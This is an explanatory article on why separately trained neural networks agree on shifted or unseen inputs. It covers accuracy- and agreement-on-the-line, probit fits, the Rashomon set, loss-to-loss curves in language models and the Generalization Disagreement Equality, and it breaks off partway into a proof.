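# Agreement-on-the-line and ensemble disagreement: how tightly training data fixes behavior on unseen inputs

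## Accuracy, agreement and constraint on unseen inputs

Agreement-on-the-line is a statistical pattern in the outputs of neural networks trained separately on the same task. Researchers measure how often the two networks in a pair give the same answer, once on familiar data and once on data from a different source. When they plot these two rates for many pairs, after a simple rescaling, the points often fall close to a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) described this pattern a year after *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documented a similar one for accuracy. In a related practice, ensemble disagreement, researchers compare several networks' answers to a single input and treat disagreement as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Both raise the question of what makes networks that started from different random numbers give the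 same answer on an input unlike anything in their training data, since the training data are only one possible cause.

### Training runs and the rates that compare them

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a network might label a small photograph "cat", "truck" or one of eight other categories. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains 50,000 such photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Training starts with random values for the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and changes them in small steps until the outputs mostly match the labels. One execution of this procedure is a training run. The seed is the number that sets the run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so runs with different seeds produce different networks. Language model training uses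 seeds in the same way. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs in which the seed set only the initial weights and the order of the training data.

The random seed mostly changes which photographs a network gets wrong and hardly changes how good the network is overall. In the standard CIFAR-10 setup of *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), runs averaged 94.42% correct, and a few lucky seeds passed 95%. But among networks trained for 64 passes through the data, the one that did best on one half of the test photographs was no better than average on the other half.

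In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, as CIFAR-10's test photographs do. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source, and this change in source is called a distribution shift. Even a slight shift can lower accuracy, as it does on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set whose makers closely followed the original procedure. Other shifts include artificial fog added to the original test photographs and, for a network that identifies wild animals, pictures from camera traps in new places.

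Accuracy is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly. A network that labels 9,400 of the 10,000 test photographs correctly has an accuracy of 94% and an error rate of 6%. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two networks give the same label, right or wrong. If two networks give the same label on 9,300 photographs, their agreement is 93% and their disagreement is 7%. For networks h and h′ and an input x with true label y, the accuracy of h is the probability that h(x) = y, and agreement is the probability that h(x) = h′(x). The definition of agreement doesn't include y, so we can measure it on unlabeled OOD photographs, while measuring accuracy requires labels.

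Agreement alone does not determine accuracy. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong. They disagree on no inputs if they make the same 100 mistakes with the same wrong labels, and on 200 if they are never wrong on the same input. If both are wrong on b inputs and their wrong labels differ on d of those, they disagree on 2(100 − b) + d inputs, which can be any number from 0 to 200. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) gives the general range as 0 to 2ε for two networks with error rate ε. In its experiments, disagreement was close to ε, though the arithmetic allows any value in that range.

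Two models can be equally accurate and still agree on few inputs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with a language model fine-tuned under seeds 42 and 52. Each version is 60% accurate, but their predictions match on only 20% of cases. That is the lowest agreement possible at this accuracy, because two models that are each wrong on 40% of inputs can disagree on at most 80%.

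Inferring accuracy from agreement is less reliable than inferring agreement from accuracy. If two equally accurate networks choose between two labels and disagree on 100 of 1,000 inputs, each is wrong on 50 of those 100. They could both be right or both be wrong on any of the other 900, so each network's total errors could be anywhere from 50 to 950.

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually with nothing but the seed to tell them apart, whose outputs the user compares or averages. Five CIFAR-10 networks from five seeds, with the majority label as the joint answer, form one. An ensemble also supplies probabilities. If 80 of 100 networks label a photograph "cat", the ensemble's probability for "cat" is 0.8. (Practitioners more often average the probabilities that the individual networks output, which can give a different figure; Jiang and colleagues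 count labels.)

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated ensemble gives photographs a 0.8 probability of showing a cat, 80% of them do. Jiang and colleagues note from earlier work that single networks tend to be overconfident and ensembles much less so. Calibration depends on the data as well as the ensemble, so an ensemble that is well calibrated on clear photographs may be poorly calibrated on foggy ones.

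### The probit scale

Because accuracy and agreement both lie between 0 and 1, trends that would otherwise be straight bend when plotted on linear axes. On a linear axis, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 54% covers the same distance as a rise from 95% to 99%, although the first removes 8% of a network's errors and the second removes 80%.

The probit scale spreads out rates near 0% and 100% more than rates near 50%. It replaces a rate p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the horizontal axis with a share p of the area under the normal curve to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 97.7% becomes about 2, and 100% becomes infinite. An increase from 50% to 54% covers 0.10 units on this scale, and an increase from 95% to 99% covers 0.68.

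A real fit shows the effect on a line. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on CIFAR-10.2, Baek and colleagues found that the probit of OOD accuracy is about 0.768 times the probit of ID accuracy, minus 0.287. Converting a few points of that line back to percentages gives:

| ID accuracy | ID, probit scale | OOD, probit scale | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.09 | 46% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 64% |
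| 95% | 1.64 | 0.98 | 84% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.50 | 93% |

Between 60% and 80% ID accuracy, each extra point of ID accuracy comes with about 0.9 points of OOD accuracy. Between 95% and 99%, it comes with about 2.4. These networks therefore lie on a curve when plotted on linear axes, and a straight line through the 80% and 95% rows would predict an OOD accuracy slightly below zero for a network with 30% ID accuracy.

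The usual measure of how well a line fits is R², the share of the variation in the plotted values that the line accounts for. At an R² of 1, every point sits on the line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared ordinary and probit axes on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection. Straight lines reached an R² of 0.981 and 0.984 on ordinary axes, and 0.996 and 0.995 on probit axes. The rise from 0.981 to 0.996 is a substantial improvement because it cuts the unexplained share of the variation from 1.9% to 0.4%.

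The probit scale conveniently straightens the accuracy curve, but its good fit is weak evidence for any particular explanation of the curve. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted two joined line segments to the accuracies of 66 ImageNet models on ordinary axes and got an R² of 0.997, within 0.0004 of the probit fit. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation stays bent even on probit axes in datasets with spurious features, which are properties that predict the label in the training data but not after the shift.

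### Two senses of constraint

Constraint is how narrowly training fixes a network's output on a given input. The word can refer to either of two quantities, and it is easy to measure one and mistake it for the other.

Constraint across runs concerns a single training procedure, specified by its architecture, training data, optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) and pretrained starting point, if there is one. Researchers can measure it by running the procedure with many seeds and examining the spread of outputs on the input in question. Constraint across all fits concerns every network that fits the training data, including networks that no run of the procedure would produce.

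Researchers who study the multiplicity of good models call the larger collection the Rashomon set, a name that *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) traces to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as every model in a family whose loss on held-out data is within a tolerance of the best. This set can be searched exhaustively for some simple classifiers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), for example, uses integer programming to count conflicting predictions over all the competing models. No one can do this for neural networks in general, so Apicella and colleagues train 100 networks per setting and keep the good ones. They call the result an *empirical* Rashomon set because it contains only the models their procedures can reach.

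A model with two weights shows how much agreement between runs can differ from constraint by the training data. The model's output is w₁a + w₂b, and every training example has a = b, with a target of 1 when both are 1 and a target of 0 when both are 0. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. On a new input with a = 1 and b = 0, the output is w₁, which the training data leave completely free. Yet gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, always changes the two weights by equal amounts here, so a run that starts at w₁ = u and w₂ = v ends with w₁ = ½ + (u − v)/2. If every run starts with both weights close to zero, every run outputs something close to ½ on the new input. The runs then agree almost perfectly, entirely because of the starting point and the optimizer.

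If every network that fits the data gives the same output on some input, then all runs that fit the data will give it too, but agreement among runs does not establish that every such network does.

If constraint means that every network fitting the training data must agree on unseen inputs, though, the data may constrain almost nothing. A large enough network can fit its training data and still output any label on a chosen new input. Requiring good accuracy on held-out ID data narrows the possible outputs on ID inputs but leaves them mostly open on OOD inputs. A usable standard has to cover more networks than one training recipe produces but fewer than all that are mathematically possible, and which ones to include is debatable.

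Training runs may agree because of something they share other than the training data. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each combination of medical dataset and architecture. All 50 started from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights, and only the initial values of the last layer differed. The networks were not unanimous on 1.2% of samples for one combination, which used blood cell images, and on 50% for another, which used breast ultrasound. The blood cell data may determine the diagnosis, but the shared starting weights may also have contributed to the agreement, and this design cannot separate the two effects.

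How much networks disagree also depends on which source of randomness is varied. When Apicella and colleagues varied only the initial weights, the networks often disagreed more than when they varied only the order of the data or only dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. Yet fewer of the networks with varied initial weights came within tolerance of the best, so having more good solutions doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement among them.

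Suppose five networks train on photographs in which every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. Grass is a spurious feature, but "has grass in it" fits the training data as well as "has the shape of a cow". Each network then labels a photograph of a cow on a beach. If the networks split three to two, 4 of the 10 possible pairs agree. If they are unanimous, all 10 pairs agree, so agreement is 100% whether they all correctly answer "cow" or all wrongly answer "not a cow".

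The split shows that the training procedure left the answer open. Unanimous answers are harder to interpret. All five networks could be wrong because they all rely on grass, and comparing them with one another would not reveal that shared mistake. All five could also be right even though the cow photographs they trained on fit both rules. They might agree because their architecture favors shapes over textures, or because they all started from a pretrained model whose own training photographs included cows in other places.

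*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes a related distinction between two kinds of failure. If the wrong feature fits the training data better than the right one, networks trained the same way should share the defect. But when several features fit the data equally well, networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on unseen inputs. The cow photographs are an example of the second kind, though networks trained on them may still learn the same feature.

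*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) reviews the empirical work on agreement, including Baek's and Jiang's, and observes that none of it gives conditions under which independently trained models will agree. Such conditions would help, but networks can meet them for reasons that have little to do with the data. The narrower question is therefore what must be true for agreement between networks to show that the data fixed their behavior.

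## How accuracy on shifted data tracks accuracy on familiar data

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs for about a decade, which raised the worry that reported accuracies partly reflected the tuning. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new version of each test set. They drew 2,000 new photographs from the collection used for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Flickr, a photo-sharing site used for ImageNet, and followed the original selection and labeling procedures as closely as they could.

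Every model lost accuracy on the new photographs, between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet. But the rankings barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and stayed 64th.

The newest models gained more on the new photographs than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained little if tuning had inflated their scores. Each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on ImageNet with about 1.1. Recht and colleagues concede that a penalty from tuning that was the same for every model would also fit these results, but they think it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder.

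In a further experiment on ImageNet, researchers built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all with correct labels. They chose the photographs by how often crowd workers had picked them as showing a given class. When the researchers matched the original test set's selection rates, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. When they took only photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, it was 3.2 points lower, and when they took the most popular photographs, it was 2.1 points higher. On all three sets, the models' accuracies still lay close to a line when plotted against their accuracies on the original set. How people choose the test photographs therefore greatly affects the size of the drop but barely affects the ordering of the models.

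### Why a line might appear

Recht and colleagues offer a small model of how this could happen. Give every photograph a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct label be Φ(s − τ). That chance equals the probability that a standard normal draw z satisfies z + τ < s. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then z + τ is normal too, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Averaging over the photographs gives

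accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill s on any such test set. Eliminating s from the functions for two test sets gives a straight line relating their probit accuracies. With subscript 1 for the old test set and 2 for the new one, the line has slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). A slope below 1 means that difficulty varies more in the new set, and a negative intercept means that the new photographs are harder on average.

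The researchers present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It depends mostly on the assumption that one number can describe a classifier and one number a photograph. A network that was excellent on animals and poor on vehicles would violate this assumption, and a test set with more vehicles would push it off the line.

### The experiment with 3,000 models

Miller and colleagues asked how far the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. For each shift they followed the same three steps:

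1. Train many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, seed, training algorithm and amount of data.
2. Test each model on held-out data from that source and on data from another source.
3. Plot each model as a point, with its two accuracies on probit axes.

They trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 evaluations of the models and their intermediate checkpoints. Each row below gives the fit for one shift.

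| Training data | What changes in the OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the 2019 rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, rebuilt with other annotators | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the 2019 rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images | later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose pose the model estimates | lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
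| iWildCam-WILDS, wild animals, ImageNet-pretrained models | new camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | new camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

A line fits the last row poorly, leaving 46% of the variation unexplained. Some shifts don't produce a linear relationship, such as switching to tissue slides from a new hospital or adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 photographs.

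R² can be very high even when predictions are off by a point or two, because the collections mix weak classical methods with strong networks, which makes the total variation large. The distance from the line in percentage points is a stricter test. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, the line gives OOD accuracy to within one point for every model that simply minimizes its average error on ID training data. CIFAR-10.1 is too small to settle this for any single network, because with 2,000 photographs and 88% accuracy, the sampling error alone is about 1.4 points either way.

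Developers can change many things about a model without moving it off the line. On CIFAR-10.2, the researchers varied model size, regularization and optimizer settings, tested networks after every pass through the data, and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the training photographs. In each case the points stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99. A network trained on 500 photographs does much worse than one trained on 40,000, but the line still predicts its OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. The researchers found the same on CINIC-10 (a test set with CIFAR-10's classes but ImageNet's photographs), on foggy CIFAR-10 photographs, on YCB-Objects and on the satellite images.

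Logistic regression, kernel machines and nearest-neighbor classifiers also fell on the line. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a photograph by looking up the most similar training photographs. It has no layers and isn't trained by gradient descent, so a shared architecture or optimizer can't explain why it falls on the same line as a deep network. The two do share their training data and the pair of test sets.

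Older theory did not anticipate any of this. Its standard results bound the gap between the two accuracies:

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d,

where d measures the distance between the two data sources, for example the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. On a plot, the inequality allows a band around the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, and any pattern of points within the band satisfies it. It can pin down OOD accuracy only when d is small, which forces OOD accuracy to be nearly equal to ID accuracy. The measured points lie well below the diagonal and are still highly predictable.

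### Working through the CIFAR-10.1 line

For CIFAR-10.1, Baek and colleagues fitted a line with slope 0.842 and intercept −0.216:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.842 × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.216.

A network with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.842 gives 1.385, subtracting 0.216 gives 1.169, and Φ(1.169) is about 88%. For a network with 85% ID accuracy, the same steps go from 1.036 to 0.873 to 0.657, and Φ(0.657) is about 74%.

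The accuracies that Recht and colleagues had published three years earlier give a rough check on the fit:

| Model | ID accuracy | CIFAR-10.1, measured | CIFAR-10.1, from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (not a neural network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.4% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 94.4% |

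The line is off by at most two points, and the largest error is for the one model that isn't a neural network.

Whether more accurate networks are also more robust depends on the measure of robustness. As ID accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, the gap between ID and shifted accuracy shrinks from 10.6 points to 7.1, and Recht and colleagues interpret a shrinking gap as improving robustness. But the ratio of shifted error to ID error grows from 1.7 (25.6% versus 15%) to 2.4 (12.1% versus 5%).

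The fit also shows how loose the older bound is. Since networks at 85% accuracy lose 10.6 points, d must be at least 0.106 for the bound to hold. With that value, the bound allows a network at 95% to score anywhere from 84% to 100% on CIFAR-10.1.

### What moves a model off the line

A model's height above the line is its *effective robustness*, a term that Miller and colleagues take from a 2020 study by Taori and others. If β(a) is the OOD accuracy that the line gives for ID accuracy a, then

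effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

The subtraction removes whatever a model gains on the shifted data by being better at the original task. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models. It removes the part of each OOD score that in-domain performance predicts, then measures whether the remainders on two OOD tests rise and fall together.

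Few attempts to produce models that lie above the line have worked. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work that tested adversarial training, data augmentation and several other methods on ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images and found no improvement over ordinary training. In the 2019 study, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell almost exactly on the line.

Randomizing some of a model's answers can, however, raise it above the line while making it less accurate. If the network with 95% ID accuracy and 88% OOD accuracy instead gives a random one of the ten labels on half of all inputs, its ID accuracy falls to 52.5% and its OOD accuracy to about 49%. The line gives an OOD accuracy of 43.5% for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so the altered network has gained more than five points of effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out this construction themselves. It shows that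 the line is an empirical fact about models that people train in practice, and that height above it means little for a model that has lost much of its accuracy.

Pretraining is the more interesting exception. The ten CIFAR-10 classes also occur in ImageNet, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 *zero-shot*, meaning with no further training, by restricting their answers to those classes. The zero-shot networks formed a line of their own, closer to the diagonal than the ordinary one but still below it. They had never trained on CIFAR-10, so nothing in their training should have favored its original test set over the rebuilt ones. Their smaller drop suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10, but since they still dropped, the rebuilt test sets also seem to be somewhat harder for current methods.

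When the researchers fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 (continued training them on its photographs), the networks returned to the ordinary line. They were more accurate on both test sets, but no more accurate on the new one than the line predicts from their ID accuracy. The same happened with satellite images. On iWildCam's animal photographs, however, the pretrained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and the strength of weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) during fine-tuning also affected the trend. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the results differ because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many viewpoints and iWildCam's training photographs show them from few, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above. If they are right, the extra accuracy on shifted data also comes from data, in this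 case ImageNet, which the term "in-distribution" does not cover.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports scores for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. A zero-shot CLIP network has 68.35% accuracy on ImageNet and 61.90% on ImageNet-V2. That is about 6 points above the 55.7% predicted by the line that Baek and colleagues fitted to 50 ImageNet models (slope 0.946, intercept −0.309). After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network scores 81.30% and 70.60%, only 0.3 points above the line's prediction of 70.3%. The line and the CLIP scores come from different evaluations, so a difference of half a point isn't meaningful, but one of 6 points probably is.

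The fine-tuned network is still almost 9 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 65.6%. Effective robustness and OOD accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions on one shift and in the same direction on another.

### Loss-to-loss lines in language models

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, plotted one loss against another in the way that Miller and colleagues had plotted accuracies. One axis held the loss on general text and the other the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints,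 the points followed curves of the form

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test.

The two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Subtracting the E terms and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope κ.

To find out what determines the curve, the researchers retrained models, changing one thing at a time. They compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model. A transformer relates each token directly to earlier ones, while a state-space model carries forward a running summary of them. The researchers also varied the tokenizer (the rules that split text into tokens), model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay. These changes had little or no effect on the curve. Changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset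 shifted it slightly.

Their matched pairs show how large the two effects are. Each model below has about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Pretraining data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
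| | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Switching architecture changes the average test loss by at most 0.16, while switching from FineWeb-Edu to either of the other datasets changes it by at least 0.64. These effects vary across tests. For Llama, more than two thirds of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and the Pile comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46 (5.27 for Mamba, 5.73 for Llama), though their losses on FineWeb-Edu text are identical. Moving Llama from FineWeb-Edu to the Pile changes its ARC-Easy loss by only 0.23. The claim in the paper's subtitle that "data determines" the curve is a fair summary of the averages, but it doesn't hold for every test.

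Miller's results on subsets are consistent with the results on these datasets. Models stay on the line when 99% of CIFAR-10 is removed at random, which reduces the amount of data without changing its source. The line moves when one web collection is replaced with another, because the data then comes from a different source.

Later work has relied on this result and to some extent confirmed it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) adopt the working assumption that, with the data fixed, models with equal loss have equal capabilities. They call this the "perplexity–capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) and check it on transformers that normalize their signals either before or after each layer's computation. On several tests, the two designs followed a common trend. Lourie and colleagues also accept that changing the data breaks the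 correspondence. Their comparison stops at 134 million parameters, and the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were not much larger, so neither result provides much direct evidence about today's commercial systems.

Other 2026 experiments kept the data fixed and still found models that depart from the pattern:

- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide network of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers after the same 250 billion tokens. The wide one had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks, the tests given after pretraining.
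- *Nexus* (2026) introduces an optimizer that reaches nearly the same pretraining loss as the one it modifies and reports better downstream results.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay. In three of its five groups, some models with similar pretraining loss performed differently downstream.

These departures do not overturn the larger finding. The first is slight, the third is occasional, and the second involves an optimizer built for the purpose, a possibility that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had left open. All three also measure downstream performance after training with scores that count right and wrong answers, which are noisier than the loss on correct answers that Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured. But they show that architecture and optimizer can still have some effect when data and loss are the same.

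Lower loss can even accompany worse test scores when the data changes between training stages. In the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), lower loss went with better test scores during the first stage of pretraining, but lower final losses went with worse scores in the second. The developers suspect that the second-stage data did not match the tests.

Performance on single tasks is less regular than average performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, attribute part of the problem to averaging loss over all tokens, which hides which tokens a model predicts well. They trained a network to extrapolate from earlier checkpoints, and it predicted accuracy on 66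 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for the usual logistic curves.

### Equal accuracy without equal answers

The accuracy line is limited in the same way because accuracy is an average over many inputs, so two networks at the same point on the plot can make different mistakes.

In the skill-and-difficulty model, accuracies can fall on a perfect line whether or not equally skilled networks fail on the same photographs. In the original version, a network labels a photograph correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Suppose that difficulties have a variance of 1 and that equally skilled networks succeed or fail independently given the difficulty. If two networks each have 88% accuracy, exactly one of them is right on about 16% of photographs. If chance is removed, so that a network is right whenever its skill exceeds the difficulty, accuracy becomes Φ((s − μ)/σ).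 This again gives a perfect line on probit axes, with slope σ₁/σ₂, but equally skilled networks now fail on exactly the same photographs.

Real networks are somewhere between the two. Recht and colleagues noticed that convolutional networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10 and took this as a possible sign that the models were rather similar.

For language models, *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares losses token by token rather than on average. If one model's loss is 2 units higher on one token than on another, a second model trained on the same data tends to show the same difference, even if its losses are lower overall. This held across many optimizers and moderate changes of architecture, although different optimizers produced weights and internal representations with little similarity. It could fail when the training data came from different sources. This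 token-level pattern is much stronger evidence of a common effect of the data than a line through averages. However, the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so two models can have the same loss at every position and still rank different wrong tokens first.

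## Why two training runs disagree about as often as each is wrong

The disagreement rate of two networks is often close to their error rate, although it could be anything from zero to twice that. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) conjectured that this holds generally for classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. Two such classifiers of the same type, trained independently on data from the same source, should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with the true labels.

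The experiments compared pairs of networks with the same architecture, each trained on a separately drawn dataset of the same size. According to Jiang and colleagues, disagreement stayed close to the error rate across a range of dataset sizes. The same held for decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of simple tests, and for kernel support vector machines, which compare inputs with selected training examples. So the explanation can't depend on anything specific to neural networks.

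Nakkiran and Bansal proved the property for nearest-neighbor classifiers, under certain assumptions about the data. Suppose 80% of the photographs almost identical to a new one show a cat and 20% show a dog. Each classifier copies the label of the closest photograph in its own training set, so its answer is in effect a random draw from those labels. The true label of the new photograph is another such draw. Two classifiers therefore agree with each other as often as either is correct.

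### Networks that share their training data

One would expect two networks to disagree much less when they train on the same photographs and differ only in seed than when they train on different photographs. Jiang and colleagues tested this with ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They varied five training settings, including network width and learning rate, and trained two copies under each combination until they fit the training data almost perfectly. The copies differed in their initial weights, in the order of the data or in the data itself, in which case each copy got a separate half of the training set.

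Disagreement was close to the error rate in every arrangement. In relative terms, it was typically 0% to 11% higher than the error rate with separate data and 0% to 23% lower with shared data. To look more closely, the researchers trained 100 networks per arrangement on only 10,000 photographs, so the error rates below are high.

| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
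|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

On CIFAR-10, training both networks on the same photographs lowers their disagreement only from about 35% to about 30%. On CIFAR-100 it falls further, from about 70% to 59%, so it matches the error rate less closely. Giving both networks the same initial weights but different data does not visibly change their disagreement, as the first two rows show.

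Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so it is an easy way to estimate error. A single pair of networks gives a rough estimate. For CIFAR-10 networks that differed in initial weights, the gap between error and disagreement averaged 11% of their mean with one pair and 3.4% with four pairs. Disagreement also rose and fell with error across training settings, though part of that fit comes from combining networks trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the training photographs) and networks trained without it. When only the data order differed, R² was 0.94 across all networks but about 0.73 within each group.

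The match sometimes fails even on familiar data. Disagreement and error rates differed noticeably for simple fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but matched when the networks were trained on only 2,000 digits.

### From calibration to equality

The disagreement rate between two runs matches their error rate only when both are averaged over the whole test set. Nakkiran and Bansal found many inputs where disagreement exceeds error and many where error exceeds disagreement. This contradicts one candidate explanation, that every run labels easy inputs correctly and guesses at random on hard ones. If that were true, the two rates would be equal on every input. Both would be zero on an easy input and 90% on a hard input with ten possible labels. A full explanation must therefore account for why the inputs with more disagreement balance those with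 more error.

Jiang and colleagues found an answer in calibration. Suppose a task has two classes, and on some photograph 80% of runs choose class 1 and 20% choose class 0. Two random runs disagree when one chooses 1 and the other 0, which happens with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

The true label doesn't enter into this. If the photograph belongs to class 1, a random run is wrong 20% of the time, and if it belongs to class 0, 80% of the time. Neither figure is 32%. Now take all the photographs that split the runs 80 to 20 in this way. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of them belong to class 1, and the average error is

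0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%.

If only half belong to class 1, the average error is 50%, while disagreement stays at 32%.

More generally, let q be the share of runs that choose class 1 and r the share of those photographs that belong to class 1. Disagreement is 2q(1 − q), error is r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q, and the difference simplifies to

error − disagreement = (r − q)(1 − 2q).

The difference between error and disagreement is zero when the ensemble is calibrated (r = q). It is also zero when the runs split evenly, whatever the true labels are. A given amount of miscalibration changes the difference most when the runs are unanimous. If q = 1, disagreement is zero and error is 1 − r, so unanimous mistakes, which a calibrated ensemble never makes, add to error but not to disagreement.

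Jiang and colleagues call the match the *Generalization Disagreement Equality*. For a random pair of runs h and h′ of one training procedure,

average of disagreement(h, h′) = average of error(h).

To prove it for any number of classes, they use a relaxed form of calibration that pools the classes. Let q_k(x) be the share of runs that give input x the label k. For each value q between 0 and 1, define two totals:

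N(q) = Σ_k P(q_k(X) = q)

C(q) = Σ_k P(q_k(X) = q and Y = k)

N(q) counts how often any class receives a share q of the votes, and C(q) counts how often a class with that share is also the true one. A photograph with 80% of votes for "cat", 10% for "dog" and 10% for "deer" therefore adds one to N(0.8) and two to N(0.1). The ensemble has *class-aggregated calibration* if C(q) = q · N(q) for every q. Too many votes for "cat" can offset too few for "dog", as long as the totals over all classes satisfy this equation at each q. In the experiments, class-aggregated calibration held much more closely than calibration within each class.

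The proof then takes three steps, written here with sums (if the vote shares vary continuously, integrals replace them):

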